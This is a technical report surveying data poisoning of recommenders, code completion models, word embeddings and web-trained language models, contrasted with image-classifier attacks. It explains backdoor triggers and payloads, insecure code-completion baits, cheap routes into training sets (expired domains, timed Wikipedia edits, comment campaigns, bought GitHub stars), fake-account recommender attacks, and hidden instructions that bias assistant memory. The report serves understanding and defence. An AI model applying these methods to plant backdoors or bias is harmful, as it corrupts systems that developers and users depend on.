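# Data poisoning of recommender systems, code completion and text models, and how it differs from poisoning image classifiers

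## What data poisoning is, and how image attacks work

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Each added or altered example is called a poison. Attackers can do this because developers rarely write their own training data. They gather it from sources that strangers can contribute to, including web pages, public code repositories, product ratings and clicks.

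Data poisoning predates modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The best-known public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took it down in less than a day because users taught it to be offensive. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam classifier. NIST still considers real attacks hard to mount, since the attacker needs some control over training. The incidents it lists all involved systems that kept learning from new user input after release.

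Most data poisoning research is on image classifiers, models that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers and noted that the vast majority of the literature is about computer vision. The field's vocabulary and standard methods come from computer vision, although recommenders, code completion models and text models learn differently.

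### Attacks that resemble data poisoning

An evasion attack alters the input to a model that has already been trained, for example by changing some pixels of a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where evasion would not work. A retailer wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's emails but cannot edit them. It can, however, send its own emails to people in the organisation that uses the filter, and the filter will later train on those emails.

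In model poisoning, the attacker directly changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues tried both data poisoning and model poisoning against code completion. For data poisoning, they added specially written files to the code the model trained on. For model poisoning, they trained the finished model further on the same files. Model poisoning requires control of part of the supply chain, such as an editor plugin or the server that does the training. Data poisoning requires less access, because the attacker only needs a repository that the developer chooses to include in the training data.

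*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for altered data, while others also use it for a tampered training process. Anyone judging how exposed a system is should check which meaning a paper uses, because the success rate of an attacker who ran the training is weak evidence of what an attacker who can only upload files could achieve.

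Microsoft (2026) uses "AI Recommendation Poisoning" for a technique in which companies hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks one, the instructions are meant to enter the assistant's memory and bias its later recommendations. Despite the name, this is not data poisoning, because no training data changes. The target is also a chat assistant, not a recommender system in the usual sense.

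### What attackers aim for

Some attackers want to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. NIST calls this availability poisoning, since it makes the system useless to its legitimate users. It is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, because a developer who monitors ordinary accuracy figures will see them fall.

A targeted attack changes the result on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. In the spam-filter example, the retailer wants the filter to block one competitor's mail but otherwise keep working, since a broken filter would prompt someone to investigate. The attacker does not alter the chosen inputs themselves.

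A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger and a payload that leaves the model's other behaviour almost unchanged. The trigger is the input feature or context in which the attacker wants the poisoned model to misbehave, and the payload is the output the attacker wants there. For an image classifier, the trigger might be a sticker and the payload a wrong label. For a code completion model, the trigger might be the point where a programmer chooses an encryption setting, and the payload an insecure choice, which *You Autocomplete Me* calls the bait.

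Defenders can't rule out a backdoor just because outsiders can't change users' inputs. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, since someone has to put the trigger into the input. That is true of a sticker on a road sign, but in the code attack the trigger is a context that programmers produce in their normal work, so the attacker doesn't have to insert it. Fendley and colleagues allow for this in their scheme, in which an attacker may modify the training examples and leave the test inputs untouched.

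### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually write the attacker's task as two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other:

$$\min_{D' \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(D')\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(D') = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(D \cup D';\, \theta)$$

- $D$ is the clean training data, and $D'$ is the set of poisons. (Cinà and colleagues write $D'$ for the two together, so the symbol needs some care when reading across papers.)
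- $\mathcal{A}$ is the range of poisons open to the attacker. It usually caps their number, and often how far each may depart from a genuine example. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, added at most 8 to or subtracted at most 8 from each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, along with a slight shift of colours.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss, a measure of how badly a model with those weights fits the data.
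- $\theta^*(D')$ is the set of weights with which the victim ends up after training on $D$ plus $D'$.
- $L_{\text{atk}}$ is the attacker's loss. It is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants.

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which the victim carries out. The attacker works on the outer problem and can change the weights only by choosing $D'$.

Cinà and colleagues show that all three aims fit this form and differ only in the attacker's loss. For an availability attack, $L_{\text{atk}}$ is the model's ordinary error on clean examples with the sign reversed, so a lower value means a worse model. For a targeted attack, it is the ordinary error on clean examples, which the attacker now wants to keep small, plus the error on the chosen inputs measured against the attacker's preferred labels. A backdoor attack uses the same sum with the trigger added to those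 inputs.

Solving this exactly is infeasible for any sizeable neural network, because the attacker has to train a model from start to finish to score a single candidate $D'$. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that a pool of $n$ examples gives $2^n$ possible training sets, so trying every subset of 100 examples would take about $10^{30}$ training runs. The natural shortcut is to compute a gradient, which measures how much the attacker's loss would change if a given pixel of a poison were slightly brighter. But the pixel affects the loss through every step of training, so the calculation has to run back through all of them. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the straightforward method would need terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a toy dataset of small handwritten digits.

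Much of the technical work on poisoning tries to approximate that gradient. Muñoz-González, Wongrassamee and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, did so by running the learning procedure in reverse, which sharply reduced the computation needed. Three years later, Huang and colleagues judged that this compromised simple models but not deep networks. Their own method, MetaPoison, uses a surrogate model, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. It trains the surrogate for only two steps on clean data plus poisons, measures the attacker's loss, and adjusts the poisons to lower it. It repeats this 60 times. Crafting 500 poisons for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, took about six hours on one graphics processor.

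Two steps are enough, even though real training takes tens of thousands, partly because the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which the victim's training will go through the data. A rough gradient that holds for many networks is therefore more useful to the attacker than an exact one for a single network. Huang and colleagues found that poisons tuned closely to one surrogate failed on freshly initialised networks, so they averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and restarted each one from time to time.

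Exact gradients have since become feasible too. Engstrom and colleagues save a few snapshots of the training run and recompute the steps between them as needed, which works for models with billions of parameters. They also had to redesign the training routine, because gradients through a standard one were often infinite. Their attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had only lowered it to 91%. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues had called it unclear whether accuracy-lowering attacks can seriously damage deep networks in practice. The 14-point drop is substantial evidence that they can, though CIFAR-10 is a small benchmark. The method also relies on repeating a training run exactly, with the same data order and random choices, which an outsider could do only for a surrogate model.

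Researchers still use this formulation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests a faster solver on it, using MNIST for the poisoning experiments. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies which poisons to include when the target is a language model. Its method chooses them by repeatedly retraining a surrogate model on promising sets. The two classic image attacks avoid solving the full problem.

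### BadNets: a patch and a wrong label

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors without optimising the poisons. In their first experiments, on MNIST, the trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary MNIST image. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the model to produce, and trained the network on the enlarged set.

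The network still has to recognise the digit in clean images, but the altered copies have labels that don't match the digit shown. The bright pixel reliably distinguishes the altered copies from the clean images, so the network learns to respond to it. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that detected the trigger.

A network trained on clean data got 99.5% of the test digits right. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single-pixel trigger. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In another version, the trigger was meant to make the network label each digit as the next one up, which worked more than 99% of the time. A test set contains only clean images, so checking accuracy on one would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack still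 worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, a small share for that experiment but a very large one for anyone trying to poison data collected from the public.

They then attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the payload was the label "speed limit" on a stop sign. The poisoned models labelled 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the model labelled it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

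| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy barely changes, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the models would pass validation. But with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class that served as the payload, fell by 12 points. A developer who checked accuracy class by class would have had a reason to look further.

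The attacker in *BadNets* also has more power than a data poisoner. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who outsources training to a dishonest company that can change anything it likes. In some of the digit experiments, they had to adjust the training settings to make the network fit the poisoned data. In a follow-up, they retrained the sign detector on Swedish signs. Its accuracy with the sticker present fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a retrained clean model. They then lowered it to 45.1% by multiplying the weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, which is model poisoning because it changes the weights directly. The basic pairing of a trigger with a wrong label does carry over to data poisoning.

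### Poison Frogs: a correct label and a hidden resemblance

A person who checked the training set would catch the *BadNets* poisons, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong. Shafahi and colleagues introduced the clean-label poison, whose label looks correct to a person. Their attack is targeted and has no trigger. It makes the model misclassify one particular test image, which the attacker does not alter.

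The attacker picks a target image $t$, say a photograph of a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that the model should wrongly report, say a dog. The poison $p$ is an image that still looks like the dog but that the network represents internally almost as it represents the fish:

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 \; + \; \beta \, \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ can be any image, and $f(x)$ is its features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer turns them into a label. The first term is the squared distance between the poison's features and the target's. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base image, pixel by pixel, and the constant $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the dog. The computation starts from the base image and alternates between a small step that brings the features closer to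 the target's and a small step back towards the original pixels.

A human labeller sees a dog and writes "dog". When the victim trains on the poison, the model has to place the poison's point in feature space on the dog side of its dividing line. The fish sits at almost the same point, so it ends up on the dog side too. Researchers call this feature collision. The attack needs no inner training loop, so it is far simpler than the two-level problem, but the attacker must know the network that computes $f$.

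Shafahi and colleagues first tested their attack on a victim who downloads a pretrained network, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different target test image each time, and a single poisoned image was enough in every case. An earlier attack on the same task had a 57% success rate. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

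The set-up contributed a good deal to the perfect score, as the researchers say. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The researchers do not expect 100% on such tasks in general.

Retraining all the layers made the attack much harder. The experiments used a small network and CIFAR-10, starting from weights already trained on clean data. A single poison now failed, because the early layers adjusted until the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target stayed where it was. The attack therefore used about 50 poisons made from varied base images, each blended with a faint copy of the target at up to 30% opacity. This made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It made the network classify airplanes as frogs for 53% of randomly chosen targets, and for 70%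 when the targets were airplanes the model already classified with low confidence. At 30% opacity, the overlay is often, but not always, hard to spot in such small images.

Even this victim model started from pretrained weights. Huang and colleagues report that feature collision fails when the victim trains from random weights, and MetaPoison was meant to work in that case. Later tests of image attacks under changed conditions have further qualified the earlier results.

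### What the image attacks need, and how the other systems learn

Both attacks rely on an image staying recognisable after it is altered. Feature collision depends on this most, since it changes pixel values by tiny amounts, using a gradient to find the direction. *BadNets* needs only to overwrite a small patch of the image. Words, unlike pixel values, cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts. NIST notes that text consists of discrete units, and that replacing a word can change the meaning of a sentence or make it look odd.

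Both attacks are also designed for classifiers with a fixed set of labels. The attacker wants the model to output one of those labels, so successes are easy to count, and the poison works by changing which inputs fall on each side of a decision boundary. The term "clean-label" only makes sense when each training example has a separate label that a person can check. None of the other systems in this report has quite this structure.

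A recommender learns from a record of which users rated, clicked or bought which items. A common design gives each user and item an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar things close together. Training adjusts these embeddings until combining a user's with an item's reproduces the known ratings. Simpler designs use co-occurrence counts, here the number of users who chose both items in a pair, and suggest items that are often chosen together.

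A code completion model is a language model trained on source code, typically from public repositories. Given the code so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in the file, so nobody has to label the data.

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, much as the recommender represents users and items. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster et al., 2020) describes how embeddings, usually trained on large public collections such as Wikipedia or Twitter, place words with related meanings near each other. Training depends on how often words appear close together in the text, so anyone who can add sentences to the collection can change those counts.

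## Working out what an attacker can add and must know

Being able to add text, code or ratings to a collection is only the start of an attack. The additions also have to reach the training set, and the attacker has to know enough to choose useful ones. Security engineers write such assumptions down as a threat model. For data poisoning, it should answer five questions:

1. What can the attacker write to?
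2. How much of it survives into training?
3. What does the attacker know about the data and the model?
4. Can the attacker see the model's outputs, and so check whether the attack worked?
5. Does the attacker control the input at the time of use?

The last answer determines whether the attacker can insert a trigger or must rely on one that users produce themselves, as in the code attack.

For an outsider with no special access, typical answers look like this:

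| | Online shop's recommender | Code model trained on public repositories | Language model trained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can write to** | Ratings, clicks and purchases from accounts they open | Files in their own repositories | Comments, wiki edits, their own sites, expired domains they buy |
| **Survives into training** | Whatever the shop's fraud checks miss | Files that pass filters for popularity, licence, duplication and quality | A small share: about 0.13% of attempted pages in a simulation with comments |
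| **Knows** | Public ratings and reviews, rarely the model | Much of the likely training data and the general type of model | Public web crawls and, for open models, the filters too |
| **Sees outputs** | Yes, recommendations shown to their own accounts | Yes, by using the product | Yes, but only after the next model comes out |
| **Controls input at time of use** | No, other customers' histories are their own | No, programmers write the code | Usually not, unless the attacker is the user or supplies a document the model reads |

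Research has focused on what poisoned data does once it is in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) complained in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a huge literature assumes the attacker can modify the training set. They and others have since measured several ways an attacker can get data into training sets.

### Fake accounts and bought stars

An attacker can poison a shop's recommender by registering fake accounts. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks in which the attacker controls a set of fake users and sometimes also alters an item's text or pictures. A seller might do this to promote one product, and a competitor of the whole platform might want to make every recommendation worse. Each fake action takes money or effort and may expose the account, so the attacker can make only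 a limited number. Poisoning costs much more when the shop learns only from paid orders than when it learns from clicks.

Some recommenders train partly on users' devices, which send updates to a central model. A fake user can also tamper with those updates, which is called model poisoning.

Anyone can upload a file of code, but it enters the training data only if the model's developer chooses the repository it is in. Schuster and colleagues pointed out that developers usually chose popular repositories, measured by GitHub stars, which any account can give. In the 2020 archive they used, about 600 stars put a Python repository in the top 5,000, and several websites claimed to sell stars.

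Developers still use stars to filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists having few stars among the reasons for excluding a repository from its software-engineering data. The market in fake stars has grown, however. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one repository and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories within the same 30 days. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. After removing repositories that probably hadn't sought them, it identified 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts in apparent star-buying campaigns. At the peak, in July 2024, such repositories made up 16.66% of those that gained at least 50 stars that month.

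That is good evidence that popularity can be bought, but the study does not cover model training, and most of the campaigns seem to have promoted phishing and malware. About 84% of the repositories showed activity for less than ten days, and GitHub no longer hosted 90% of them by January 2025. A poisoner would need a repository that stays up until a developer collects it for training.

The poison would then have to pass the other filters. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a family of code models, reports that preprocessing cut the raw GitHub data by about 98%, before a model scored the remaining files for quality. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) starts from permissively licensed repositories without duplicates, and keeps those in which at least 20% of the code files import another file from the same repository. These filters mostly test whether code is original,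 tidy and legal to use, and an attacker can write code that meets all three criteria, so a 98% cut doesn't mean that a poison has a 2% chance of getting in.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues found two cheap ways to poison datasets that developers were already using. The first exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses, though the buyer can't change the captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who trains on it see different content.

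At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

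They also tested what such access could do by replacing 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and training an image-and-text model on the result. All the images were on domains that $1,000 would buy. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second attack, with another 1,000 images, made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. So $1,000 would buy enough domains to poison a finished model, although both attacks were on images.

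The second method applies directly to text. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site, so dataset builders use the snapshots it publishes periodically. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. That program worked through the English articles in a fixed order on the 1st and 20th of each month, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of the reversions they studied came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%.

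The 6.5% figure is a calculation, since the researchers made no edits. They expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below it. The effect on a model would also depend on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia would touch about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents.

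Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on LAION-400M or on CC3M, a smaller captioned-image dataset. The maintainers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a file, after the researchers warned them. Checking the hashes stops the attack but also discards many harmless images, since websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

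### How much of a comment campaign survives

A modern language model learns mostly from general web pages, where an attacker can write in the comment section without owning anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach training. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment survives text extraction}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

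The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, then ran the extraction and filtering tools used for Dolma 3. Pages with planted comments passed the filters nearly as often as pages with the original comments (5.5% against 7.2%), so the poison wasn't the reason most pages failed. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes a page's score.

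An attacker who wants $n$ poisoned documents in the training set has to try about $n/P$ pages. An earlier study found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

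Both numbers are rough, since Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters and posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection would block some comments. They also found that placing poison in adverts on other people's pages doesn't work, because Common Crawl saves the page before the adverts load. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training on it. Rephrasing removed the nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

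### Websites built to influence chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. TildeOpen's developers treated the network as a threat and removed its domains from their training data.

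The idea that the sites exist to feed language models comes from the American Sunlight Project, a US group that called the practice "LLM grooming" in 2025. *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* explains that the group inferred this purpose from the design of the sites, which were very awkward for human readers. Leaked documents offer more direct evidence of intent, though about a different operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on plans by Russia's Social Design Agency for reference websites meant to be scraped into AI datasets. One plan, aimed at Germany, involved more than 200,000 pages.

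It is much harder to show that any of this has changed what a model learned. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a propaganda page can affect an answer without ever having been in the training data. Most of the measurements are of that kind:

- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, against 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for just 1% of those citations, and the researchers mainly blame the way the assistants search.
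- The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked two models about claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that both repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. The models were searching the web as they answered, and the topics were the ones on which they would find little else.
- Centrum.cz, in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, describes an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR. The German Pravda site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, but chatbots named the network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries.

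Low citation counts don't rule out a training effect, because a model can repeat something it learned in training without citing a source. A proper test would turn web search off and compare a model trained with the network's pages to one trained without them. Graf and colleagues ran a comparison like this with planted text about rival brands. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After further training on ordinary conversations, the gap fell to 2.6 points. Controlled experiments therefore show that training effects are real. For the actual campaigns, there is good evidence of attempts and of influence through search, but not yet of poisoned training.

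A defender can block a site from search results at any time, but removing something a model has already learned is far more difficult. In GDI's test, an exclusion list of 191 sites reduced the number of answers for which Claude's search returned a listed site from 30 out of 34 to one.

### Full, partial and no knowledge

An attacker has full knowledge if they know the training data, the model's design, how the victim will train it and any weights it starts from. An attacker with partial knowledge knows some of this, such as a sample of the data or the general type of model, and uses a surrogate for the rest. An attacker with no knowledge has neither the data nor the details of the model and must rely on general facts, such as which products are popular. Papers often call these levels white-box, grey-box and black-box.

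A threat model should treat what an attacker knows about a recommender and which of its outputs the attacker can see as separate questions, because the term "black-box" can mislead. Wang and colleagues say that attackers typically see a recommender as a black box, but a shop may display its ratings publicly and will show its recommendations to anyone with an account. An attacker can then train a surrogate on the public ratings, and the result depends on how well the attack transfers from the surrogate to the shop's recommender.

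It is realistic to assume that attackers have partial knowledge of most public systems. The attacker in Schuster and colleagues' work needs a large collection of popular repositories and a few coarse facts about the code model, but not its exact design. One of these facts is whether the model takes programmers' comments into account, which Schuster and colleagues established for Deep TabNine, a commercial product, just by using it. For word embeddings, attackers have worked from a 10% sample of the corpus. The expired-domain attack requires only the list of addresses, which the dataset's maintainers publish.

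Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. An outsider who has to guess it may have a lower success rate than those papers report.

### Stating the budget as a count and a share

Suppose an attacker adds 20 poisoned files to a training set of 80,000 clean ones, so that they make up 0.025% of the data. In a set of 80 million clean files, the same 20 would make up 0.000025%, and the attacker would have to add 20,000 to reach 0.025%. Readers therefore need the number of poisoned files to judge how much work the attacker did, and the percentage to judge how diluted those files were.

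A larger share of a dataset can amount to far fewer examples. At the domain prices, a thousand dollars bought 0.61% of FaceScrub but only 0.05% of LAION-400M. FaceScrub has only about 100,000 images, so its share was about 600 images, while the LAION-400M share was about 200,000. The count is closer to what the attacker must create, such as accounts, files or comments. Whether share or count better predicts the damage varies between systems. To find out, an experiment must vary the size of the clean set as well as the number of poisons.

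Poisoning rates also depend on the unit being counted. Graf and colleagues' 0.13% is a share of pages, while the 0.1% in their training experiment is a share of tokens. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so a page counted as poisoned may consist almost entirely of text the attacker didn't write. The two similar percentages therefore describe very different amounts of poison.

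## Measuring how far fake accounts can move recommendations

Someone who attacks a recommender usually wants more people to see one particular item. Researchers therefore measure success by the hit rate, the share of real users whose recommendation list contains the target item. HR@10 is the hit rate when each list holds ten items.

A hit rate is hard to interpret without the unpoisoned model's score for comparison. The rate tends to rise with the length of the recommendation list and fall with the size of the catalogue. Some studies also promote five items together and count a hit when any of the five appears. By that rule, a recommender that filled lists of 20 at random would score about 3% on a catalogue of 3,232 films and 0.1% on one of 91,599 books. The experiments below include catalogues of both sizes.

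How many fake accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on how the recommender turns past choices into scores.

### Similarity between items

Suppose a shop's page for item A lists the items most similar to A. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i \, n_j}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of users who chose item $i$, and the co-occurrence count $c_{ij}$ is the number who chose both $i$ and $j$. The square root stops very popular items from looking similar to everything.

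Item A has 100 users. Its rival B has 50 users, 25 of whom also chose A. The attacker's target, T, has 4 users, none of whom chose A. The attacker opens accounts that each choose only A and T.

| Fake accounts | Similarity of A and B | Similarity of A and T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.330 | 0.321 |
| 16 | 0.328 | 0.332 |

At 16 fake accounts, T moves above B. Each account adds one to the A–T count and slightly lowers B's score, because A now has more users who didn't choose B.

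A's own user count appears in both similarities, so it cancels out of the comparison. With $m$ fake accounts, T passes B when

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{n_T + m}} > \frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_B}}$$

In a shop a hundred times larger, A has 10,000 users, B has 5,000 and they share 2,500. If T still has 4 users, the attacker needs 1,254 accounts. The number of accounts needed grows almost in proportion to the shop's size, so for this kind of recommender the share of fake accounts predicts the damage much better than their number.

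An attacker who only wants a lower place on the list needs fewer accounts. In the larger shop, passing an item that is half as similar to A as B is would take 317 accounts. The target's existing users can increase the number needed. If T had started with 50 users in the small shop, none of them shared with A, the attacker would have needed 33 accounts instead of 16.

These fake accounts have the simplest possible histories. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) treats designing fake profiles as an optimisation problem.

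### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation gives each user $u$ an embedding $x_u$ and each item $i$ an embedding $y_i$. The predicted rating is their dot product, $\hat r_{ui} = x_u^\top y_i$, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training chooses the embeddings that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i) \in E} \left(r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda \Big(\sum_u \lVert x_u \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i \rVert^2\Big)$$

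where $E$ is the set of known ratings and the constant $\lambda$ keeps the numbers small. If the users' embeddings stay fixed, the best embedding for an item is

$$y_i = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_u x_u x_u^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_u r_{ui}\, x_u$$

with both sums running over the users who rated it. An item's embedding is thus a kind of average of the tastes of its raters. A fake account acquires a taste from the other items it rates, and it pulls the target's embedding towards that taste.

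In a toy model with two numbers per embedding, one for crime fiction and one for gardening, crime fans are at (1, 0) and gardeners at (0, 1). T is a gardening book that four gardeners have given a score of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, its embedding is (0, 0.8), so the predicted score for a crime fan is 0. If a single fake account with a crime fan's history gives T a score of 1, the embedding becomes (0.5, 0.8). Every crime fan's predicted score then rises to 0.5, however many crime fans the shop has.

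Many shops have only clicks and purchases to learn from, and their models usually treat a user's failure to choose an item as weak evidence of dislike. One experiment in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) gave each choice a weight of 20 and each non-choice a weight of 1. With those weights, the hundred crime fans who ignored T keep its crime number near zero, and the attacker needs five accounts to reach a score of 0.5. With 10,000 crime fans, the attacker needs 500 accounts.

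The example is simplified, because real training also changes the users' embeddings, but it shows why fake accounts can sway one factorisation model much more easily than another. If a model learns only from known ratings, a few fake accounts can change the recommendations for an entire group of users with similar tastes. If it also learns from missing ratings, the number of fake accounts needed again grows with the number of customers.

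### Random, average and popular-item profiles

Early papers called these attacks shilling. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to O'Mahony and colleagues and say that Lam and Riedl (2004) then studied its effects systematically. Each of Lam and Riedl's fake accounts gave the target a high rating and rated some randomly chosen filler items to resemble an ordinary customer. The filler ratings scatter around the average of all ratings in a random profile, while an average profile requires the attacker to know more because it gives each filler item roughly its own average rating.

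Mobasher and colleagues studied popular-item profiles, also called bandwagon profiles, in 2005. Filling a fake account's profile with popular items gives it something in common with many real users, so a recommender that compares users will treat it as similar to more of them. In 2007, Mobasher and colleagues added profiles designed to push an item down.

These profiles are easy to produce because none depends on the victim's algorithm, but they have little effect on more recent models. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, with fake accounts equal to 1% of real users. Random profiles raised HR@20 for a factorisation model from 6.14% to 6.20%, and popular-item profiles raised it to 6.30%. The clean score varied by about half a percentage point between runs, so neither increase can be distinguished from chance.

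### Optimised profiles

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, replaced the hand-made rules with the two-level optimisation used against image classifiers. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm and all its settings. The attacker may try to make all predictions worse, promote or bury one item, or promote an item while disturbing other predictions as little as possible.

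Li and colleagues tested their attack on 20 million MovieLens ratings and found that it moved predictions more than random ratings did. The most damaging version picked its filler items at random, and a simple statistical test could tell its accounts from real ones. A version that imitated real users' habits was slightly less damaging but passed the same test. However, the study measured changes in predicted ratings, and a higher predicted rating does not necessarily move an item into anyone's top ten.

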